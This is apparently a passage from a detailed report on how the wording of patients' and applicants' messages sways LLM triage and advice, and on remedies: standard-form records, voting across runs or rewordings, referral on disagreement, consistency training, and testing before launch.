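Software that gives recommendations to patients can't use the exemption, so it meets the definition of a device. But the FDA may not review it, because one of the agency's earlier policies for patient software, still in place, lists functions it doesn't intend to regulate actively. These include software that takes users through a questionnaire about their symptoms and recommends a suitable type of health facility. It is unclear whether an open conversation with an LLM counts as a questionnaire. Device status also depends largely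 on intended use, and OpenAI says ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment.

JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January the FDA withdrew its older guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The FDA's decision support guidance, reissued three weeks later, still refers readers to the withdrawn document.

A replacement suited to LLMs is at an early stage. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, outlines a framework in which the FDA's demands would depend on a product's clinical importance and how independently it acts, but it doesn't set or propose policy. According to the law firm Katten (2026), the paper also raises the idea of a "competency assessment" loosely based on physicians' training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical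 use. It considers how to monitor both products whose output varies between runs and the general-purpose models they are built on.

Paired messages such as Tom's and Martin's would fit easily into the benchmark stage. They would be worth repeating whenever the underlying model changed, since an update could alter how tone affects its output even if the product built on it stayed the same. The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes their advice as widely varied.

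### American rules outside the FDA

A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. It classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Many uses in patient care and decisions about federal benefits are presumed to qualify. Agencies had until April 2026 to test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, train the staff who run them, and offer affected people a human review or appeal where appropriate. Senior officials can waive these requirements.

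The memorandum requires testing that reflects real conditions. An agency could reasonably include reworded cases in that testing, but it doesn't have to. These rules apply to a veterans' hospital, because it is part of a federal agency, but not to a private hospital using the same model.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. These insurers must periodically review the tool's performance to maximise accuracy and reliability, and only a qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The law also requires the AI to consider the patient's circumstances "as presented by the requesting provider". An insurer therefore can't remove the doctor's account to avoid its framing, so it has to check whether the tool gives the same answer when two doctors describe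 the same patient differently.

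## Does putting every case into a standard form help?

A hospital or housing office can usually choose what its AI model reads, so it could have every input rewritten into one standard form before the model processes it. This is called canonicalization. If a frightened message and a calm one produce the same record, the model can't treat the two writers differently. But another model usually does the rewriting, and it has to select which of the writer's words to treat as facts.

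### From a message to a record

Canonicalization takes four steps.

1. Extract the facts that matter for the decision.
2. Write them in fixed fields, in a fixed order and plain wording.
3. Move opinions and interpretations to a field of their own, or leave them out.
4. Give the judging model the record and nothing else.

Suppose a clinic receives this message: "Sorry to be a pain, I know how busy you are. My tummy's been sore since last night. It started in the middle but now it's low down on the right. I've been sick twice and my temperature was 38.2 this morning. My husband says it's only the takeaway and he's probably right. I'm 34."

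| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Age | 34 |
| Main problem | Abdominal pain |
| Timeline | Began last night in the middle, now low on the right |
| Present | Vomited twice, temperature 38.2°C this morning |
| Absent | Nothing ruled out |
| Not stated | Severity of pain, possible pregnancy |
| Opinions | Husband blames a takeaway, patient thinks he is probably right |

The record omits the apology, and a blunter message with the same facts would produce the same record. Pain that moves to the lower right, with fever and vomiting, suggests appendicitis, and this pattern is easier to see in the table than in the message. Staff can see what to ask from the "not stated" line. Opinions have their own line, as Omar and colleagues recommended for referral notes, so the clinic can hide them from the model.

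*DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that uses a similar record, with separate fields for the timeline, positive findings, negative findings and tests. Later steps take facts about the patient only from that record. If the judging model also received the original message, the apology could affect its answer again.

### Stating both probabilities

The clearest test of a standard form uses odds rather than symptoms. Zhang and colleagues built FrameBench-HPS, a set of 240 invented decisions about health, money, education or careers, and legal or consumer disputes. In one, a person is considering a treatment that a doctor has recommended. In another, a person is considering putting $8,000 of savings into a friend's startup. Each decision is presented with four chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), and each chance is worded in three ways, which makes 2,880 prompts.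 The gain wording might give a 60% chance of a good outcome, the loss wording would then give a 40% chance of not getting one, and the third wording is neutral.

Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain. Their answers to the gain and loss wordings differed in 32.4% of the 6,644 complete groups, but they switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer in 63.3% of groups. The other six models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B) changed theirs in 21.6% to 33.4%.

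In 92% of the changes, the loss wording turned a "yes" into "uncertain" or an "uncertain" into "no". Outright reversals are rare, but the smaller changes could still matter in triage, where an "uncertain" could determine whether a person looks at the case.

The researchers tested two remedies on 32 of the scenarios, which they rewrote in conversational language. They ran every version three times through GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first remedy replaced the odds with a standard sentence that gave both probabilities, with the chance of success first. The second, frame-robust prompting, kept the original odds but told the model to identify both probabilities and ignore whether the wording was positive or negative.

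| Prompt | Answer changed | Yes-no reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | 36.81% | 0.95% |
| Conversational wording | 34.20% | 0.52% |
| Conversational, both probabilities stated | 6.68% | 0.35% |
| Conversational, told to ignore framing | 22.83% | 1.56% |

Repeating the same conversational wording changed the answer in 7.12% of comparisons, and stating both probabilities brought the changes between wordings down to about this level of repeat noise. This was almost inevitable, because both wordings produce the same standard sentence, which made the two prompts identical. Even a badly written standard sentence would therefore have removed the framing effect just as completely.

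The result therefore doesn't show that the advice improved, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether any of it was correct. They also don't report trying the standard sentence with the chance of failure first. That order might have produced different advice just as consistently.

Removing the framing effect with an instruction was harder, because the model still received two different texts. If repeat noise stayed at about 7%, the instruction removed roughly two-fifths of the effect. Instructions helped even less in the gender test by Young and Matthews, where telling DeepSeek to ignore demographics barely changed its bias against women.

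These are invented requests for personal advice, not triage cases. The researchers took the probabilities from their own templates, whereas a triage service would have to find the relevant facts in free text. No rule converts a remark like "it's probably just wind" into a standard finding the way subtraction converts a 60% chance of success into a 40% chance of failure.

### Working through a triage guideline

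A service can also standardise the reasoning by making the model work through fixed steps. In *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) used records of 16,107 consecutive adult walk-in visits to a German emergency department. Agreement between the models' and nurses' Emergency Severity Index levels ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.18 to 0.747. Only structured stepwise prompting reached the top figure, which is close to the 0.79 that Mirhaghi and colleagues found in human triage. Benning and colleagues conclude that this kind of prompting seems to matter more than a model's size or design.

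Nurses had already recorded the complaint as a category and the vital signs in fixed fields, so these cases were largely in a standard form before any model received them. Answers still varied in 23% of cases when the same case was repeated. A standard form can remove differences between two descriptions of a patient, but it can't remove variation between repeated answers to the same description.

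In another design, a fixed rule makes the final decision instead of the model. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) describe telephone triage software that reads the note a nurse writes during a call. GPT-5.2 extracts the patient's age, sex and reason for calling, chooses one of 314 guidelines and answers its questions with yes or no. The questions are ordered by urgency, from those where a yes justifies an ambulance to those where a yes allows care at home. The rule then gives the patient the triage level attached to the first yes. If that question is about pain that has moved to the lower right, the level is the same whether or not the patient apologised.

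The table compares this system with two simpler uses of GPT-5.2. The last column gives the share of cases where the answers differed across ten runs. Those runs covered 50 of the cases and were scored on a coarser scale.

| Method | Accuracy, 566 cases | Under-triage | Over-triage | Varied over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers each guideline question, fixed rule decides | 95% | 4% | 2% | 6% |
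| Reads the guideline, then decides | 90% | 5% | 4% | 12% |
| Decides without the guideline | 47% | 10% | 44% | 20% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from giving the model the right guideline. Answering the questions one by one, with the fixed rule and links to other guidelines, added the last five points. The 47% baseline is also harsh, because the model had to choose among detailed outcomes without seeing the rules that define them. When it chose directly from five broad levels instead, it was right in 67% of cases.

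The guidelines' publisher wrote each case to test a single question in one guideline, so the cases suit the system unusually well. On two sets of cases from other researchers, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that those cases needed a clarifying question, but the system can't ask one and treats anything not mentioned in the note as absent.

That rule could let framing affect the advice again. People who play down their symptoms may also leave some out, and the system would record each omitted symptom as a "no". Janiszewski and colleagues didn't test this. They repeated identical notes, so the last column measures how much results varied between repeats, not how sensitive they were to framing.

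### Can wording change the extracted facts?

An extractor is also a language model, and its output depends on how someone asks for the facts. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) gave two models the same hospital discharge summaries with three sets of instructions. The first set was ordinary prose, the second had the model quote its evidence first, and the third was a questionnaire. All three covered the same fields, including one main reason for admission from a list of 47.

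Changing the instructions changed the main reason in about one in eight summaries from GPT-5.4 and in 26% to 32% of those from the smaller GPT-5.4-nano. Switching between the two models while keeping the instructions the same changed it in nearly half. Murin ran both models at temperature zero, but some of these changes could still be random variation between runs.

The models also filled in 17 fields with "yes", "no" or "not documented". When GPT-5.4-nano's answers differed between instructions, 1.9% of the disagreements were between "yes" and "no", and 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented". Janiszewski's system avoids this second kind of disagreement by treating "not documented" as "no". That makes the record more consistent, but the record no longer distinguishes a patient who denies chest pain from one nobody asked about it.

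Murin changed the instructions and the model but not the summaries, so the study doesn't show whether an anxious tone would change the extracted facts. A tester could run both versions of a minimal pair through the extractor and compare the two records before triage. If the records match, any difference in the advice is random variation between runs; otherwise, the tester can see which field changed.

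In the abdominal pain example, a poor extractor might enter "stomach upset after takeaway" as the main problem. The judging model would then receive the husband's opinion recorded as fact. Such an error could help explain why, in the study by Huang and colleagues, having the same model rewrite stigmatising notes in neutral language didn't remove their effect. Staff who see only the record wouldn't notice the mistake, so they need to be able to open the original message.

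### What a form leaves out

Even an accurate record can omit something useful. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of presenting 353 real visits to a children's emergency department. Models read the nurse's free-text note, a short summary of it, fields that people had filled in, or fields that a model had extracted from the note. The table shows how often two of the nine models disagreed with the nurse's triage level.

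| Input | Qwen2.5-7B, disagreed | Under-triage | Over-triage | MedGemma-27B-IT, disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text note | 59.4% | 6.0% | 53.4% | 45.6% |
| Short summary | 51.7% | 20.7% | 31.0% | 45.5% |
| Fields filled in by people | 61.4% | 17.9% | 43.5% | 82.4% |
| Fields extracted by the model | 56.7% | 8.7% | 48.0% | 64.5% |

Seven of the nine models disagreed with the nurses more often when given the human-filled fields than when given the free-text note. Aljohani and colleagues suggest that the fields left out cues that were in the note. They also write that models did worse with model-extracted fields than with human-filled ones, but in their own figures seven of the nine did better with the model-extracted fields. So having a person fill in the form doesn't guarantee a better record.

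Summaries reduced disagreement in eight of the nine models, and Aljohani and colleagues consider them the best input. But Qwen2.5-7B's under-triage more than tripled, from 6.0% to 20.7%. Its most dangerous errors, giving level 2 patients a less urgent level, rose from 5.4% to 11.4% of all cases. A department that looked only at total disagreement would have missed these increases and adopted the summaries.

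A physician compared 50 summaries with the original notes and judged 90% of them faithful. Most of the faulty ones were missing information, and none contained invented details. Omissions could explain part of the rise in under-triage, though the study doesn't test this.

When physicians reviewed 100 of the cases, they agreed with the nurse's level in 74, so some of the models' apparent errors may have been the nurse's. The researchers also chose visits with unusually complete records, which probably makes extraction look easier than it is on a busy night.

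A service can recover some lost signals by asking for them. If it asks every carer a direct question about worry, like the one at Monash Health, and records the answers, it can leave the anxious tone of a message out of the record without losing the warning.

### The form and the instructions also frame the case

The designer of a standard form decides which answers are possible. *Beyond Binary Audits* (Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard, 2026) tested the effect of this using ten invented cases of pain after surgery, each in eight versions with different races and genders. Four models decided whether to prescribe an opioid and how much. In one condition they could choose a one-week or four-week supply, and in the other they could also choose two weeks or "none of the above".

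An expert had marked one week as correct for every case. When the researchers added the extra options, the share of one-week answers fell by an average of 21 percentage points, or 14 points if the prompt also contained passages from pain guidelines. The effect varied widely between models. With the guideline passages, GPT-5.4 chose one week slightly more often when it had more options, while GPT-4o-mini's share of one-week answers fell from 96% to 56%.

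These falls may not be lost accuracy, though Roy and colleagues treat them that way. The expert had chosen between one week and four, and might have preferred two weeks if offered it. Their follow-up is stronger evidence of framing. They added details such as mental health history to the cases and changed the middle option from two weeks to three. GPT-4o-mini chose the middle option 89.7% of the time when it meant two weeks and 87.3% when it meant three, so it seems to have favoured the middle option almost regardless of the dose. GPT-5.4's share fell from 54.8% to 40.6%.

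The order of the guideline passages also mattered, at least for GPT-5.4. When the researchers reversed it, the model's accuracy on whether to prescribe at all fell to 86%, while the other three models stayed at 97.5% or above. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so some of the difference may be random variation between runs. Still, a service that supplies guidelines to its model should keep them in a fixed order and test other orders before launch.

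The order of the form's fields may also matter, since the main complaint usually comes first. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tests triage in conversations that models see in stages, and its title gives the main finding. If the same happens with written records, a wrong entry in the first field could outweigh correct entries further down.

The style of the instructions can also affect the result. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) asked four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini) to score 50 invented patients' risk of psychiatric hospitalisation. One version of the instructions was neutral, while others stressed logic, stressed the human consequences, or told the model to use its judgment as a clinical expert. They also added up to 50 supposedly irrelevant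 facts to each patient's 15 relevant ones and measured how far the score moved.

On average, scores changed most under the logical instructions and least under those that called for clinical judgment, so asking a model for strict logic may not make it more consistent. But the styles also came with different rules for calculating the score, so the style of the instructions may not be the only cause.

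The models gave weight to facts that a standard record would normally omit. Drinking coffee lowered one patient's stated risk, while having a driving licence raised another's, supposedly because it could be a barrier to care. However, the researchers' list of irrelevant facts also includes exercise and relationship status, which a psychiatrist might well want to know. Designing a standard form requires the same kind of judgment about every field.

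Panda and colleagues report that the first five added facts caused the largest jump, and the shift then mostly levelled off. Random variation between repeated runs could produce the same pattern, because the researchers ignored the direction of each shift, as Guey and colleagues did with emergency calls. The GPT-4o mini results are better evidence of a real effect, because the shift kept growing as the researchers added facts, under all four sets of instructions.

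### Who has to fill in the form?

A service could avoid extraction errors by asking everyone to complete the same form, but this moves the work to the person asking for help. Someone who reads poorly, writes in a second language or is struggling to breathe may leave much of it blank, and blanks can affect the result, as they did in the first St. Louis housing study. A form with fixed choices also has no place for a problem its designers didn't think of.

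People could instead describe the problem in their own words and have the service read the extracted record back to them. The patient with abdominal pain could then correct a wrong entry and answer questions about anything marked "not stated". Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version of their system that treats missing facts as unknown, then asks the caller about them or passes the case to a nurse. Reading the record back won't catch every mistake, because a patient who apologises for writing at all may also be reluctant to say the record is wrong.

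## Does combining several answers make advice steadier?

A service can use ensembling instead of rewriting a case into one standard form. It collects several answers about the case and combines them by vote or average. The effect depends on where the answers come from.

| Source of the answers | What a vote can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One model reads the same text several times | Repeat noise | The effect of that text's wording |
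| One model reads several wordings of the case | Repeat noise, and wording effects that pull in opposite directions | Mistakes the model makes under every wording |
| Several models read the same text | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes and wording effects that the models share |

### Repeated runs can widen the gap

Running the same prompt several times and taking the most common answer is known as self-consistency. Suppose a model rates a case urgent 70% of the time when the message sounds anxious and 40% of the time when it sounds calm. If p is the chance of an urgent rating in one run, the chance that at least three of five independent runs come out urgent is

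10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The vote gives about 84% for the anxious message and 32% for the calm one, widening the gap from 30 points to 52. More runs would push the first figure towards 100% and the second towards zero.

Voting also makes the problem harder to notice. In this example, it lowers the average repeat noise from 45% to 35% but raises the flip rate between the two wordings from 54% to 62%. A tester who only reran identical messages would conclude that voting had made the advice steadier.

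Voting can widen or narrow the gap between two wordings. With five runs, it widens a small gap if the chance of an urgent rating is between about 24% and 76%, and narrows it outside that range. If one wording gives a 90% chance and another 80%, the vote narrows the gap from 10 points to about 5. Voting therefore helps where the model already gives the same rating on nearly every run, and does harm in borderline cases, which wording affects most. Gourabathina and colleagues took the majority of three runs for every model answer, and changes of tone still lowered the models' accuracy by up to 16 points.

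Accuracy follows the same pattern. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) shows that voting improves accuracy when the model is right more than half the time and reinforces the mistake otherwise. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which used Japanese symptom descriptions, found that output was steadier at settings with little randomness, but the model still under-triaged nearly all the urgent cases.

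Reasoning modes don't remove the problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, using five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons, typically by 13 percentage points. Reasoning also left fewer questions on which most answers were wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to confident answers, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set reliably beat a plain majority vote.

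*Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* (Roberts, 2026) is the closest test of this on triage with recent models. In it, 23 LLMs, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each read 20 invented referral letters three times in July 2026. The best models' majority answers matched the consensus of four rheumatologists on 18 letters, though some models still under-triaged. Roberts didn't reword the letters or report how much majority voting improved on a single run, but the answers from every run are public, so someone could calculate that improvement.

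### Voting over different wordings

Using several wordings attacks the cause of a framing effect, because no single wording decides the answer. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, give a formula that shows the difference. If K answers are averaged, and the random part of each has the same variance,

expected squared error = (average bias of the K prompts)² + random variance ÷ K

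Combining K runs of one prompt leaves the bias term unchanged, however large K is. If the runs use K different wordings instead, their biases can cancel, but only if they differ in direction.

Suppose the service turns every message into a calm version and an anxious version, then averages the model's probabilities for the two. In the example above, both writers get 55%, so the gap disappears. Whether 55% counts as urgent then depends on the threshold the service has chosen, not on how the patient sounded.

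Combining answers to reworded messages works only if the rewordings remove the original frame. An LLM asked to paraphrase "Sorry to bother anyone, I'm really frightened" may well produce five apologetic messages, and a vote over them would keep the bias. Rewriting every message in the same fixed set of styles, such as plain, worried and brief, is safer. The original should be left out of the vote because it could still decide a close one. This method is canonicalization with several standard forms, and it shares the risk that the rewriter drops or changes a fact. An LLM judge approved all 240 paraphrases in Li's study, but one of the researchers thought 78 of them changed the task.

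Li and colleagues tested simulated robots that follow written instructions, and their results suggest that biases from different wordings may not cancel when answers are combined. One model, OpenVLA, succeeded in 85.6% of attempts with the instruction it was trained on and 47.6% with a reworded one. Combining three rewordings raised that to only 53.2%, while combining four runs of a single rewording raised it to 58.0%. An LLM probably loses less performance when instructions are reworded, because it was trained on many phrasings and OpenVLA learned only one per task. A service would still have to measure whether the biases from its own rewordings cancel out.

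Some methods reword the question and also run each version several times. *TATRA* (2026) takes a vote over the original text and n rewordings, each run r times, so four rewordings and three runs need (4 + 1) × 3 = 15 answers, or (n + 1) × r in general. Free-text advice is harder to combine because it has no fixed options on which to count votes. *Waste Not, Want Not; Recycled Gumbel Noise Improves Consistency* (2025) instead combines the model's probabilities for each next piece of text across the rewordings to produce a single reply.

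### Why more models bring diminishing returns

Adding models would steadily reduce error if each made its own independent mistakes. Suppose n models each produce an urgency score, the error in each score has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. Then

variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the correlation between models, ρ, is zero, ten models cut the variance by 90%. If ρ is 0.5, three models cut it by a third, ten cut it by 45%, and no number of models can cut it by more than half. Ten such models reduce the variance only as much as 1.8 independent ones would (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this way of counting to Kish (1965). Voting can have a similar limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when every pair of models is equally correlated,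 the chance of a wrong answer can level off above zero as more models are added.

Models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 LLMs, all older than today's. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. That rules out independent errors, although the 60% isn't ρ. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even when different companies had made them.

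In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote got some of these wrong because models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Different models often react to framing in the same way, which limits how much combining their answers can help. The hedged message about stomach pain, for example, swayed all five models in the MIT benchmark, so a vote among them would have been swayed too. Combining models is more likely to help with an effect like DeepSeek-V3.1's bias against women, which Mistral-Small-3.2 didn't share.

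The overlap also weakens the case for protecting people by having each organisation choose a different model. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each picked an LLM at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each employer had instead chosen applicants independently at random, 0.3% would have got none. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the difference is unfair.

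### Cost and delay

Five answers use about five times the computing of one. The delay needn't grow as much, because the runs are independent and can happen at the same time. Even so, processing four instructions in one batch in the robot tests took 2.98 times the resources of processing one.

A service can save some of this cost by stopping once three of five answers agree, since the other two can't change the result. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites early-stopping methods that cut the cost by a factor of up to 7.9 while losing less than 0.1% in accuracy. But stopping early also loses information about how much the answers disagree, which may be more useful than the vote.

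### Disagreement as a reason to ask a person

If the AI rates a case as urgent in two wordings and not urgent in three, a majority vote records it as not urgent. The split is a good reason to have a nurse read the message instead, because the AI's rating depends on how someone happened to describe the problem.

The service has to decide how much disagreement justifies a referral. Suppose it runs 1,000 cases in five wordings each. In 200 borderline cases, each wording has a 50% chance of being rated urgent. In the other 800, each wording has a 2% chance of getting an answer that differs from the case's usual one.

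| Rule | Cases referred | Borderline cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 0 | 200 |
| Refer only 3–2 splits | 128 | 75 |
| Refer any disagreement | 264 | 13 |

Moving from the middle rule to the strictest one catches about 62 more borderline cases but results in 136 more referrals. Most of the extra referrals come from stray answers in steady cases. A department with spare nursing time might accept that, but in a busy one the referred cases could form another queue. The rule can also treat urgent and non-urgent answers differently, so that a single urgent answer among five could be enough for a referral while a single non-urgent answer could be ignored.

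If the supplier reveals the model's probabilities, a service can use the uncertainty in a single answer to judge whether rewording might change it, which takes less computation than combining several answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, tested this on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, using a version of MedGemma-4B with extra training. Answers with probabilities near 50% were most likely to flip when someone reworded the question. Per 1,000 questions, 121 answers would flip if the model handled them all. Referring the 200 least certain would leave 46 of those flips, and referring 790 would leave about 3. The first 200 referrals achieve most of the reduction, so a service gains relatively little from referring nearly everything.

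Agreement between repeated runs is also useful, although it can't test the wording directly. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, had GLM-4.5-Air diagnose 551 simulated patients, based on hospital records, five times each. The method kept the 272 cases with the most consistent diagnoses, 3 of which were wrong, and would have passed the other 279 to clinicians. Those 279 contained 49 errors, so a clinician would read between five and six cases for each error found. With three runs instead of five, the kept cases included 7 errors, and with ten runs they included only 1. On a harder set of published case reports, the strictest useful rule kept 32% of cases, and a tenth of those diagnoses were still wrong.

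Neither kind of agreement can reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers to each medical exam question from Qwen3-8B. All eight agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers were wrong. The researchers then retrieved evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the model to reconsider. This challenge helps, since wrong answers changed 14% to 26.5% of the time and right ones 3.3% to 5.5%, but most wrong answers did not change. Combining it with a check on whether the model's reasons supported one another lowered the error rate among unanimous answers from 13.4% to 9.0%, but the system had to withhold almost half of them.

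Referral helps only if the person who receives the case handles it well. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. They may have taken the missing answer as a sign that nothing was seriously wrong. A triage service could reduce that risk by presenting a referral as a request for a full assessment and giving the patient the more urgent level until someone completes it.

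### Prompting and training for consistency

The methods described so far combine the model's answers without changing the model. Other methods try to make each answer less dependent on wording.

In *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026), the model answers a question, then rewrites it in the opposite frame, for example turning "men are more rational than women" into "women are more emotional than men". It uses both versions to write itself a short guideline for answering fairly, then revises its answer to follow that guideline. A triage version might turn "claims to be in severe pain" into "reports severe pain" and tell the model to give both patients the same triage level.

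The researchers measured framing disparity, the model's bias under the positive wording minus its bias under the negative one. Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, DeFrame cut it by an average of 92% on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. But the correct answer to every BBQ question the researchers used is "unknown", so a model can do well by withholding judgment more often. A triage model often can't do that. Some results were also weaker than the average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the disparity on gender questions fell only from 3.9 to 2.5 points. DeFrame needs four calls to the model for each question, and they can't all run at once because later steps use the results of earlier ones.

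Spelling out the service's policy in the prompt needs only one model call. Roberts's longer prompt included examples for most levels and an instruction to ignore pain severity and psychological impact. It reduced the differences in accuracy between models by a factor of five, mainly by improving the weaker ones. An instruction like that might also keep a patient's anxious tone from affecting the advice. The same instruction would be dangerous in an emergency department, where severe pain or distress can justify level 2.

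Training moves the cost to before launch. Flip-Flop Consistency, which Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, introduced, needs no correct answers to learn from:

1. The model answers each training question in 4 to 15 differently worded prompts.
2. If more than half of the answers agree, that answer becomes the target. Otherwise the training skips the question.
3. Training raises the probability of the target under every wording.
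4. It also pulls the less confident and dissenting wordings towards the wordings that gave the target most confidently.

On 11 sets of language questions, agreement between answers to different wordings rose by an average of 11.6 points in Qwen2.5-3B and 14.2 in Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy, measured by a score that balances missed answers and false alarms, rose by 8.9 and 8.0 points. In Qwen, step 3 alone produced almost all of the gain. The improvement carried over to prompts the model hadn't seen in training, but the tests included no medical cases and no larger models.

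This method trains the model toward the majority answer, which can be wrong. On two of the 11 sets, Qwen became more consistent but slightly less accurate. If a triage model underestimated the urgency of apologetic patients' cases in most of its training prompts, this method would teach it to do so in all of them. A hospital should use target answers that clinicians have checked, at least for urgent cases.

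Sadanandan and Behzadan tested an X-ray model that had such training, with correct answers supplied. On images from a different hospital system, the training cut the share of questions with a flipped answer from 74% to 13% and raised accuracy from 78.7% to 91.4%. On images from the original system, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.6%. Averaging five separately trained copies instead gave an accuracy of only 72.6% on images from the different system, because some copies were much worse than others.

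Another approach is to adjust the model's internals. In *PSF-Med* (2026), switching off one internal feature linked to wording reduced flips on X-ray questions from 15.6% to 10.8%, but also lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Adding a standard question format reduced flips to 9.2%. Switching off a feature requires access to the model's internals, which most hospitals that rent a commercial model don't have.

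### A test before launch

To check whether any of these methods works on its own cases, a service should test the whole system, including any rewriting, voting and referral rules, because each part can add or remove a wording effect.

1. **Choose the cases.** Take several hundred past cases, with extra ones near the boundaries between levels and some in which a seriously ill person wrote calmly. Judge the answers against what later happened to the patient where that is known, and against a panel of clinicians where it isn't.
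2. **Write the pairs.** Change one incidental detail at a time, such as an apology, a relative's opinion or a label in the record. Have clinicians who won't be scoring the answers reject any pair whose facts differ, and add some pairs in which the advice ought to change.
3. **Repeat both versions.** Run each one ten times, in random order and with the live settings. Work out the repeat noise for both wordings, the flips above that level, and how many flips go in each direction.
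4. **Set limits by direction before seeing the results.** A hospital might require that fewer than 1% of urgent cases come out as not urgent under any wording, but accept 10% of non-urgent cases coming out as urgent.
5. **Count the referrals.** Compare the expected number per day with the staff available, and check how staff act on them.
6. **Retest after every change.** That includes a new model version, an edited instruction and a different threshold.

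The limit on under-triage should include misses caused by repeat noise, since the patient waits whatever the cause. The limit also determines how many cases the test needs. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a hospital would need 299 urgent cases with no misses, or 473 with one miss, counting one answer per case. A smaller service could pool its cases with those of other services that use the same system.

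For systems that vote over several wordings, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) suggests measuring how often the answer to the original wording differs from the majority answer across the rewordings. It also suggests counting right answers that become wrong separately from wrong answers that become right. The share of cases in which any two wordings disagree is worth recording too, because it shows how many referrals the strictest rule would produce.

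Retesting has to cover small components as well as the main model. In the diagnosis study by Zhang and colleagues, replacing only the software that compared the five answers raised the share of cases kept from about 63% to 74% at the same threshold, with no gain in accuracy. A service should keep a fixed set of pairs for comparing versions, and some unused pairs in case developers have tuned the system to the fixed set. Suppliers can update a hosted model without warning, so a small weekly rerun is worthwhile. If a new version exceeds the limit on under-triage, the service should go back to the old version or have staff triage the affected cases until the supplier fixes it.
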